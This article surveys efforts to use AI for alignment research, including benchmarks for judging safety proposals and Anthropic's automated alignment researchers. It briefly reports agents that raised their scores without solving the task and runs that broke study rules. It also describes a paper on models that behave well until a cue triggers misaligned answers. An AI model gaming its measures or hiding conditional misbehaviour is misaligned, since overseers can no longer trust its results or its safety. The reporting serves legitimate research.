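The first step is to describe the idea as a mechanism, without invented names. The best AAR method for deception was titled "Truth-Conditional Continuation Routing", and searching for that phrase would be useless. In plain words, the method combines training on the model's own unpressured answers with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. Each part is a separate claim and needs its own search.

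Each claim then needs several descriptions, because the closest work may address a different problem. The researcher who submitted the best human idea for deception, which has the same core mechanism, cited work by Irpan and colleagues from 2025. They had trained the same small model towards its own answers to unpressured prompts, but to reduce sycophancy and resist jailbreaks. A search for "deception" could easily miss this, while "consistency training" would find it. Useful variations include:

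- the mechanism without the alignment failure
- the failure without the mechanism
- the older or academic name for either one
- the result that the project hopes to show

The researcher should run these searches on papers, forums and laboratory blogs. A deep-research tool can do much of this if asked for the closest earlier work rather than an opinion on whether the idea is new. The researcher then reads the two or three closest matches in full, since abstracts often omit details needed to tell whether two methods are the same.

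Asking a specialist comes last because their time is the scarcest. The best approach is the one Gupta and Pruthi used, which is to ask the specialist to assume somebody has already done this and say who it was. The specialist should know both the mechanism and the failure. They may also know of failed attempts that were never published as a paper or post, which no search can find.

Finally, the researcher writes down the nearest match and the difference. For the human deception idea, the record might look like this:

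- **Nearest match:** Irpan and colleagues' consistency training, on the same model.
- **Shared:** the targets are the model's own answers to the prompt without pressure.
- **Different:** the failure is deception, a short honesty instruction helps produce the targets, training concentrates on prompts where the model gave in, and some prompts apply pressure towards the truth.
- **Searched:** the places, the wording and the date.

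If the "different" line contains only new terms, the idea is not new. If it contains a real change, the project should test whether that change matters, for example by including the earlier method as a baseline. The search date matters because the search needs repeating before the write-up.

### When an old idea is worth pursuing

Few good projects are entirely new. Liu and colleagues collected 160 ICLR submissions in which a reviewer pointed to earlier work that already established one of the contributions. The conference accepted 62 of them anyway. A filter that rejects any proposal containing a known idea would have excluded those 62.

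Novelty hardly matters for some alignment work. The AAR ablation on literature surveys was run only once, so repeating it several times would be useful. The AAR researchers also didn't test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Testing whether the fixes last or whether they harm other abilities needs no new mechanism, and finding that a fix wears off could stop a developer from relying on it.

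Novelty matters more when the purpose is to find an approach the field has overlooked, or when the author claims credit for the idea. Even a planned replication needs a literature search, because someone may already have run it, and because it has to use the original study's measurements to be comparable.

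## Choosing among proposals

The scaffold behind TASTE wrote 80 draft proposals for each question, while two people on a four-month fellowship can carry out perhaps one. When drafts are this easy to produce, the hard part is picking the right one. A team that picks badly may spend most of its four months on the project before anybody can tell that it is weak.

The AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE) tests whether models prefer the same safety proposals as experienced researchers. Other benchmarks use experimental results, citations or reviewers' scores instead of researchers' opinions.

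### Ten raters and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, from the MATS fellowship and Constellation, a research centre. The researchers rated the 135 proposals in groups of three, one group per question, and four researchers rated each group. Each researcher first spent 90 minutes alone on five groups, scoring every proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence on each group as weak, medium or strong. They then paired up, discussed their disagreements on the same five groups for an hour, and revised their scores. Across both stages, each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal.

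The team measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had rated the same proposals but had not joined the conversation. Two people who persuaded each other therefore didn't count as agreeing.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
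| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which went from 53% before to 49% after. Only strong-confidence ratings made after a discussion clearly beat chance, with 68% agreement. That figure comes from only about 60 comparisons, so it could be off by 12 points either way, and it is the highest of six results, so luck probably contributed. Still, averaging two partners' solo scores produced only 57% agreement, so the conversation seems to add something that pooling scores does not.

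About a third of the recorded disagreements came from misreadings, confusing text or gaps in a rater's reading, which discussion can clear up. Another 44% came from different expectations or priorities. In 5%, the raters differed over how fully a proposal answered its question, and the rest had other causes.

Discussion rarely settles differences in expectations or priorities, but it may make a rater less sure, and the confidence filter then drops the rating. In one conversation, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. They agreed to disagree, and she marked the two proposals as roughly equal.

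For the benchmark, the team kept only strong-confidence ratings made after discussion, and only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart. The two proposals could be written for different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In the 85 pairs where other researchers' scores were not tied, those scores favoured the same proposal as the original rater 77% of the time.

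The 77% measures how often other researchers agree with the one whose rating became the correct answer, and it covers only pairs where that person was sure and saw a wide gap. On ordinary pairs from the same pool, two researchers agree about half the time. The 77% also depends on which pairs the team dropped to enforce the limit. Choosing them at random gave figures from 70% to 82%. One researcher supplied the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

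### What the models scored

Each model read two proposals, along with the instructions that the human raters had received, and gave the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first. The team averaged the answers over both orders of presentation, and over versions with and without the question that had prompted the proposals. It tested 19 models, including these:

| Model | Released | Accuracy |
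|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 59% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 41% |

The study came out on 28 August, and Opus 5 is the newest model it includes.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points ($\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 92} \approx 0.052$). Fable 5 is therefore just under two standard errors above chance, but it is also the best of 19 models. If all 19 guessed at random, their scores would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and on average the best would get about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores are very similar to this, with an average of 52%, a standard deviation of about 5 points, a maximum of 60% and a minimum of 41%. This comparison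 is rough, because the models tend to make similar mistakes and many pairs share a proposal.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 has a little real skill. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. It also scored 62% on the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most frequent proposals. Human agreement was lower on those pairs, at about 70%, which left a gap of only about eight points. But these results all use the same labels, so they are not three independent confirmations.

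The ranking also changes with the prompt. When the team asked models for their own judgement instead of a prediction about a particular researcher, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%. Showing models some of the researchers' earlier ratings as well as the instructions raised Kimi K3's score to 66% and lowered Opus 5's to 41%. The models' written explanations suggest that they inferred crude rules from those examples, such as which techniques a given researcher liked. With this many combinations of model and prompt, a few will score in the sixties by luck.

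If the headline scores were accurate, the difference would matter in practice. Over 40 choices between two proposals, a coin gets 20 right, a 60% judge gets 24 and a 77% judge about 31. The 60% judge would still get 20 or fewer about one time in eight. The scores also translate into the correlation $\rho$ that determined how much a ranker gains from extra drafts. If quality and the judge's scores follow a joint normal distribution, a judge picks the better of two random proposals with probability

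$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.31$, and 77% to $\rho \approx 0.75$. Keeping the best of 20 drafts would then raise quality by about 0.6 standard deviations with the weaker judge and 1.4 with the stronger one. Both estimates are probably too high, because the benchmark contains only pairs that a rater placed far apart, and ordinary drafts are harder to distinguish.

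Readers of the benchmark's announcement objected that the comparison was unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed their ratings and the models had not. The researchers' agreement beat chance only after that discussion. One of the benchmark's authors replied that a reasoning model should benefit more from a larger thinking budget than from a staged debate, but accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader pointed out that the models used little text and had no web search, and that ten minutes per proposal is not much for people either. Spending a few hours on each proposal might change both numbers, but nobody has tried it.

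### Where the models go wrong

Baig and colleagues identify two main causes of the models' poor results. One is the order of the proposals. Swapping them changed the stated probability by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max, the most affected model, and 4 points for Fable 5. Some of this is inconsistency, since Qwen's answer also moved by 16 points when it was given the same pair in the same order again. Averaging the two orders cancels a steady preference for the first or second position, but models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.46), perhaps because position affects the answer more when a model doesn't clearly favor either proposal.

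The other cause is that models pay too much attention to the question that prompted the proposals. People and models were both instructed to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, since all of them answered it well enough. Yet when both proposals came from the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 got 69% of the different-question pairs right but only 31% of the same-question pairs, which is worse than guessing. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There are only 18 of these pairs, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but anyone who uses a model to rank answers to one question can easily try leaving the question out.

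The team then asked five models to compare the proposals in each pair on importance, tractability and novelty separately, and calculated how these scores correlated with the models' and the researchers' choices.

| Model's score for | Correlation with its own choice | Correlation with researchers' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
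| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models preferred the proposals they rated as more important, while the researchers tended to prefer those the models rated as newer. The models could therefore recognise something the researchers valued but didn't use it when choosing. By a rough calculation, always picking the proposal a model rates as newer would match the researchers' choice about two times in three, better than any model's headline score. That rule comes from the same 92 pairs, so it would need testing on new ones. It might also reward proposals for sounding unusual, since the models rated novelty without searching the literature. The Stanford reviewers' overall scores followed novelty in much the same way, and in both studies feasibility counted for little or even against a proposal.

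### Guessing the rest of a paper

In July 2026, Roytburg and Shi posted a different test on LessWrong. They took four recent alignment papers, hid everything except each paper's main finding, and asked seven models to propose the experiments that the full paper reported. A good researcher can tell which doubts a result will raise and which controls would answer them, so how closely the models' proposals match the real experiments may indicate something about their judgement.

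Claude Opus 4.8 split each paper into separate claims and cut out all but the main one. The model under test then read the shortened paper and proposed between 4 and 64 follow-ups, naming what it would change, what it would measure and what a result would show. Opus 4.8 also decided which proposals matched a hidden experiment. A match had to change the same thing in the same way, but it didn't have to predict the right outcome. Each setting ran four times. With 64 proposals per run, the results were:

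| Paper | Hidden claims | Found by at least one model | Best single model (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |

The last paper describes models trained on recipes, some of them for poisonous fish. These models behaved well on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The models under test found the two obvious follow-ups, varying the share of poisonous recipes and trying to remove the behaviour with more safety training. They missed five claims about inoculation prompting, in which the trainer tells a model to act as an evil assistant while it learns from bad examples. The paper showed that models trained this way also look safe until a cue appears. Even after Roytburg and Shi revealed one of these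 claims, no model found the two deepest ones in 35 runs.

This may show a real gap in the models' knowledge or imagination, but the test treats a single paper as the only right answer. One model proposed checking whether a tester who hadn't seen the data could discover the trained model's trigger, a sensible experiment that received no credit. The prompt also asked for controls, ablations and generalisations, which did little to encourage proposals for another training technique.

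Longer lists also score higher on the test. On Model Spec Midtraining, Fable 5 found an average of 0.2 of the eight claims with four proposals and 4.2 with 64. A team with time for four experiments would still have to pick them from the 64, so the test measures whether the list contains good experiments but gives little evidence of whether a model could pick them out. The older Sonnet 4.6 had a higher average than Fable 5 on all four papers, though scores varied a lot between runs.

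A commenter noticed that the post's main chart wrongly marked Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, as having memorised Alignment Pretraining, a paper released that December. The commenter doubted that any model had memorised any of the papers, so didn't think the mistake invalidated the results, and worried more about the small samples and prompts that might not bring out the models' full ability. The author conceded that the training cut-off dates in the post were wrong. The original check had asked each model whether it recognised the shortened paper, and the two weaker models had probably answered yes without having seen it.

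In a new check, the models were given each paper's title and asked to name its authors. For Alignment Pretraining, no model named any of its six authors. The commenter thought that asking for the paper's contents would be an even better check. The correction makes little difference to the findings. The original analysis had left Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 out of the combined count for that paper, and including them could only raise the count from 7 out of 9.

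### Forecasting which idea will work

Whether one method beats another on a benchmark is a factual question, so it doesn't depend on raters who may disagree. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that had been compared in the same paper, such as two ways to jailbreak a model. They described each method without its results and asked language models which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained on 6,000 older pairs and tested on 1,585 newer pairs that people had checked.

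GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right before fine-tuning on the older pairs and 77% after. An answer counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two methods was swapped, so these scores are not directly comparable with TASTE's. A version trained to write out its reasoning first got 48%, so the version that improved gives a verdict without an explanation that a researcher could check. In a test on 600 pairs, giving the untrained model abstracts of related papers lowered its accuracy from 42% to 39%, while giving it summaries of the full papers raised it to 53%.

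Human experts found the task hard. Five researchers with relevant experience voted on each of 45 pairs on language-model topics, one of which was alignment, after each spending about nine minutes on the pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs, and the fine-tuned system on 29. The sample is small, but the majority vote did no better than chance on a question with a definite answer. Some of the disagreement between TASTE's raters may therefore come from the difficulty of predicting what will work rather than from vague criteria.

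Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas in the Stanford project that researchers had since carried out. The system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to new ideas.

Benchmark results can mislead because papers usually report comparisons that their own method wins, so a forecasting model might learn to spot the authors' idea instead of the better one. The researchers checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas didn't make the model favor them either, though the researchers say they can't rule out other shortcuts. The selection of papers is a bigger problem for alignment. The dataset excludes work that aims to understand or rethink a topic,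 because such papers have no winner. Correctly predicting which method will score better on a sycophancy test also doesn't show whether the test measures sycophancy well.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses outcomes from public leaderboards. Its small fine-tuned models matched or beat leading general models. However, the leaderboard records may contain errors, and the researchers haven't measured how much the forecasts help in a working ideation system.

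The evidence is strongest for choosing proposals based on a team's own past experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 2,600 experiment records from nine research settings. Giving a model lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting improved the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results by 0.27. When the model also helped choose a limited number of experiments to run next, these lessons increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and lessons from other settings increased it by 11.6%. In comparisons across 13 models, adding such lessons could help more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. A safety team could try this by keeping a log of everything it runs, including failures that never reach a paper. But the method needs experiments that return a score, and any flaws in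 that score will affect which experiments the model favors.

### Citations, reviewers and conceptual arguments

Citation counts are available for millions of papers, which makes them a tempting measure of which ideas were good. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, treating the one with significantly more citations as better. The 30-billion-parameter model picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It also did well on papers from 2025, which it had not trained on, and on predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review score.

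GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without special training, so the overall lead over it is small for a test of 1,000 pairs. In computer science, the field closest to alignment, it led 87.5% to 83.5%.

Work that many people can use tends to be cited more, but it is not necessarily the work that matters most. In one published example, the trained model chose a paper on a general training algorithm over one on producing instruction data, giving the reason that such algorithms stay relevant for longer. The chosen paper did receive more citations. However, a careful study of one kind of deception in models might interest only 30 people and still be the better project for a safety team. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers attract few citations at first. Citation counts may also miss most of the influence of work posted on forums and blogs.

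*TastyBench*, an early-stage project, tests whether models can predict citation velocity, or how fast a paper gains citations. It reports that leading models are "quite bad" at this and suggests that the measure itself may be flawed. The contrast with Tong's results may be partly due to the pairs used, since papers with very different citation counts are easier to tell apart.

Reviewers' scores are another substitute. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals rebuilt from ICLR submissions, each labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness, meaning whether the method holds up. The reviewers had read finished papers with results, so a sensible plan carried out badly may have a low score. Reviewers also disagree often enough that a single paper's label is noisy.

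None of these measures suits an argument about, for example, what would count as evidence that a model is not deceiving us. No experiment settles such an argument, and few people may ever cite it. The closest thing to a test is LMCA, a 2026 dataset by Emery Cooper and others, which relies on expert ratings of conceptual arguments that have no available ground truth. Baig and colleagues describe LMCA as the work closest to their own. They also cite Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning Index, published this year, in calling for better measurement of research that is hard to verify.

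Expert ratings are probably the best ground truth available here, but adding raters won't correct a mistake that most of the field shares. Raters will give low marks to an argument that exposes the mistake and high marks to a model that repeats it. Filtering for agreement, which made TASTE's labels usable, would make this worse by removing the disputed arguments. Researchers could check whether highly rated arguments still look sound several years later, though a developer deciding whether to release a system may not be able to wait that long.

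## What happens when the ideas are carried out

Carrying out a proposal is the surest way to find out whether it deserved its rating, but that can take months. The Stanford group that ran the 2024 blind review paid people to carry out ideas that already had scores.

### Experts carry out machine and human ideas

Si and colleagues recruited 43 experienced researchers, who each carried out one idea from the blind review. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants named their preferred topics, and the team assigned each a random idea on one of those topics without revealing its source. Participants had three months to write the code, run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They spent 103 hours on average and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 per project before computing costs.

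Participants could change details such as the dataset or the baseline but not the proposed method, and the team checked every change by hand. The team dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the participant had to invent the method. Then 58 reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from read the papers and code, with four or five reviewers per project. The review form was nearly the same as the one for the proposals, so each idea has scores from before and after execution.

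| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, but lower afterward. Their overall score fell by about two points, compared with 0.6 for the human ideas, and the difference between the two declines was statistically significant on all four measures.

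The study establishes that the AI ideas lost their lead, but the evidence that human ideas ended up better is weaker. If each project counts once, the human lead after execution could easily be due to chance. If all 181 reviews count separately, the lead looks significant on everything except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about human ideas.

The AI ideas in this study also began with unusually high ratings. They averaged 5.38 overall, compared with 4.85 for the ideas that the model ranked for itself in the blind review. Some of that difference may have come from lucky reviews, which would explain part of the later drop in ratings, but half a point can't account for a two-point drop.

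Poor execution doesn't explain the result either. Participants spent less time on AI ideas (94 hours compared with 113), but they knew the topics slightly better, and reviewers gave both sets of projects almost identical scores for code quality and for sticking to the original idea.

### Why the scores fell

Participants made about three changes per idea, whether it came from a person or an AI, most often to datasets, models and the details of prompts. The AI ideas were less realistic about cost. Six of them called for people to judge a model's answers, and participants used automatic scoring instead. One of these, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had excited reviewers because native speakers of different languages would rate the results. After the change, a reviewer complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had become more culturally suitable. Yet when Si and colleagues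 left out all six ideas, scores for the AI ideas still fell much further than scores for the human ones.

Most of the gap seems to arise because reviewers could see results only after execution. Before execution, they often assumed that a method would work and rated how interesting it would be if it did. One reviewer wrote that "Conceptual Pivot Prompting for Bias Mitigation" would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that the method might be ineffective. After execution, almost every reviewer considered the results. One gave the AI idea "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

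The finished projects also exposed problems that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned, such as missing baselines, unusual metrics and high computing costs. Scores before execution were mostly poor predictors of scores afterwards. The AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to excite them less once they were carried out. This suggests that how exciting a proposal sounds may be a poor basis for choosing it.

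Only six of the projects were about safety, and four of those came from AI ideas. Two of the four, both defences against attacks on language models, scored 4.8 and 4.5 overall, well above the average of 3.41 for AI ideas. These scores are encouraging, but the sample is tiny.

Like the blind review, this study used an old model and covered a narrow topic, but its rules may matter more. Participants had to keep the method as written, whereas researchers normally revise or abandon a method when a pilot experiment goes badly. A test that allows revision could give a different result.

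### The weak-to-strong researcher

Anthropic's AARs revise their methods after every result. The first group, which Wen and colleagues presented in April 2026, worked on weak-to-strong supervision. A small model, standing in for human supervisors, labels examples and makes many mistakes. A larger model learns from those labels, and the aim is to bring its performance as close as possible to what it would reach with correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

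The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $c$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $s$ is its accuracy when only the weak model supervises it. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace and access to a shared forum, a store for code, and a server that returned the PGR of any set of predictions. They chose what to try and in what order. For comparison, two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, or 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

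The budgets were closer than they sound. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, which would cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic's later AAR study paid its human researchers. The tasks differed more, because the researchers tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had about seven times as many hours to test them.

Unlimited submissions also inflate the 0.97, because an agent could keep trying variations until one did well on the test questions. Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, and Anthropic disqualified those entries.

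The winning ideas were mostly understandable. One, with a PGR of 0.68, was to train the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak model was most sure about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. A stranger one, Overlap Density (PGR 0.75), was to keep only the examples whose weak labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar answers. Wen and colleagues report that checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have.

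### Starting points and transfer

Varied starting points helped in this experiment. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. A team without these suggestions soon settled on a few approaches, mainly training the strong model on its own predictions. Its PGR was still almost three times the human baseline, but well below 0.97. With only one team of nine in each condition, some of the difference may be luck.

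In development runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas beforehand, and agents working from the pool did much worse than agents given vague directions. The ideas clustered around the same few approaches, and many that sounded well-founded didn't work. Agents committed to an idea in advance kept using computing time on it after the first bad result, when they would otherwise have tried something else. The researchers didn't repeat these comparisons at full scale, but the results fit the Stanford finding that a proposal's appeal is a weak guide to how it will perform.

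The methods transferred only partly. Wen and colleagues applied two of the best ones to mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding result was still double the human baseline. The other had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

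The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale. Wen and colleagues think a better way of extracting the model's own preferences might have helped, since they tried only one simple way. They also warn that agents tend to exploit features of the specific data and models they work with.

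### Ten alignment failures

The second AAR group worked on failures that people might encounter in a deployed model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first presented the results in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" from the title and describes the human researchers' methods as "one-shot". Its results section also adds "largely" to the claim that the reported methods preserve general ability.

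The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, deception, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection), and exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking). For each one, five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the same loop for up to 48 hours:

1. An AAR reads the literature survey, the leaderboard and its own notes, then searches the web.
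2. It ranks a few candidate methods and writes a short paper on the best one.
3. Other models check the code against the rules and against the paper.
4. The AAR trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes to the shared forum.

This is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping whatever raises a measured score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score was the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap it closed on each. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero, so an AAR can't win by fixing only one symptom.

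On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the AARs never saw while developing the method. The gains remained in the cases where the researchers retrained larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. The methods also did better than no training on almost every comparison in the Petri audits.

Teams needed several benchmarks to find methods that generalized. One team worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, and its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Teams that each used a single jailbreak benchmark had the same problem.

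The evidence that the fixes left other abilities intact is less convincing. The study rejected a method only if scores on a test of general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following fell clearly below their starting level, and the tests had so few questions that a drop of less than about 11 points would usually pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Using one of these fixes in a real product would require larger tests.

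The training objective also mattered more than the data, at least for sycophancy. When the researchers restricted AARs to ordinary training on example answers, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though the AARs could build any examples they liked. Allowing an objective that also compares the model's word probabilities with those of a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7%, and removing all such restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single search, but the differences are large. They suggest that an idea for a new dataset may achieve little without the right training objective.

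### How much the comparison with researchers shows

The human comparison involved 28 researchers who had each written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for at least one year, and for 2.5 years on average. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the method, but the idea had to be their own. The researchers running the study then implemented each idea, trained a model with it three times, and scored the result the same way as the AARs' methods.

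On all seven failures, the best AAR method beat the best human idea. The AARs took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

The most serious weakness of the comparison is that the human researchers could not iterate, because they never saw a result, while the AARs saw about 150 for each failure. The scoring makes this worse, because one badly chosen setting can leave a single benchmark unimproved and reduce a good idea's score to zero. A researcher with a GPU might have found and fixed such a mistake in an afternoon. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the AARs needed 8.6 hours to take the lead. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, and see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AARs search for methods, and people refine them.

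Picking the best of many noisy scores also favours the AARs. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality, on average. The best human score is inflated in the same way, but only by about one standard deviation because there are only about four human ideas per failure, and averaging the three training runs would shrink that further.

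A rough calculation suggests that the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 10 points better than it is. Each benchmark has about 200 questions. If the untrained model gets about half of them right, sampling error alone gives the fraction of the gap closed a standard error of about 7 points on each benchmark, or about 4 points when three benchmarks are combined. The true inflation should be smaller because real methods differ in quality, although differences between training runs add noise. An inflation of 10 points would matter little for deception, where the best AAR method closed 82% of the gap, but a great deal for sycophancy, where the best closed about a quarter.

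The audits are a partial check, because the researchers didn't use them to choose methods. The researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard for two failures, scoring conversations from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
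| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Models became much safer from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle, but little or no safer from the middle to the top, as one would expect if many of the top scores were partly due to luck. There are other explanations, and the researchers suggest that small models may be unable to become much safer in half an hour of training. Either way, the AARs found useful methods, but the size of their lead over people is uncertain.

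The cost advantage is clearer. An AAR cost about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting GPUs. One human idea cost up to $1,200 in researchers' time. The researchers excluded the roughly 2.4% of AAR runs that broke the study's rules.

### Whether human ideas help the agents

Human ideas didn't improve the AARs' results. Thirty runs that each started from one human idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the AARs chose their own direction. There was also no benefit in the jailbreak experiment, in which five agents started from five different human ideas.

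This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong experiment, where varied starting points helped a lot. One explanation is that the weak-to-strong agents got vague directions that left the method open, while the August AARs got finished methods and were told to implement them first. Another is that the weak-to-strong comparison was a fluke, since it used one team per condition and the jailbreak experiment used seven. Testing both kinds of starting point on the same problem would help settle the question, but nobody has done so.

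Every AAR read a survey of human research before it began, and people had chosen the failures and the benchmarks. The result therefore shows that one more human idea added little to a search that already drew on human expertise, not that human expertise was useless.

### Larger models and several failures at once

Fixing one failure can worsen another, so the researchers also ran week-long searches in which 12 AARs worked on ten failures at once. They trained two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and scored them with Petri audits. Both models became safer on all ten measures.

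The results of the searches also depended heavily on the rules people set beforehand. One rule excluded any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests than before. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring method scored 48.0 but broke this rule, and the best method that obeyed it scored 21.6. Of the 73 methods excluded on that model, 69 broke this rule. Without it, the search would have appeared more than twice as successful but produced a less helpful model.

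In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The AAR could create training data but not new training methods. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best version scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The AAR's version needed only about 2,400 training examples. But the AAR was optimising for the same audit that researchers used to compare the models, and the audit covers only the ten failures, so the scores can't show that its version was nearly as well aligned in general.

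### Papers written from start to finish

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, does more open-ended work because it also decides what to study. Lu and colleagues describe one mode that starts from code people have written for a particular topic and another that works without such templates. *The AI Scientist-v2*, an earlier paper on the second mode, reports the system's best-known result.

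*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that its developers submitted three papers that the system produced on its own to an ICLR workshop. One scored above the average acceptance threshold for human papers, and the developers withdrew it by prior agreement. According to *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review*, none of the three met the standard for the main conference.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. At that rate, three ordinary human papers would get at least one acceptance 97% of the time, and no more than one about 20% of the time. One acceptance in three is consistent with the system being as good as a typical submitter to that workshop or much worse.

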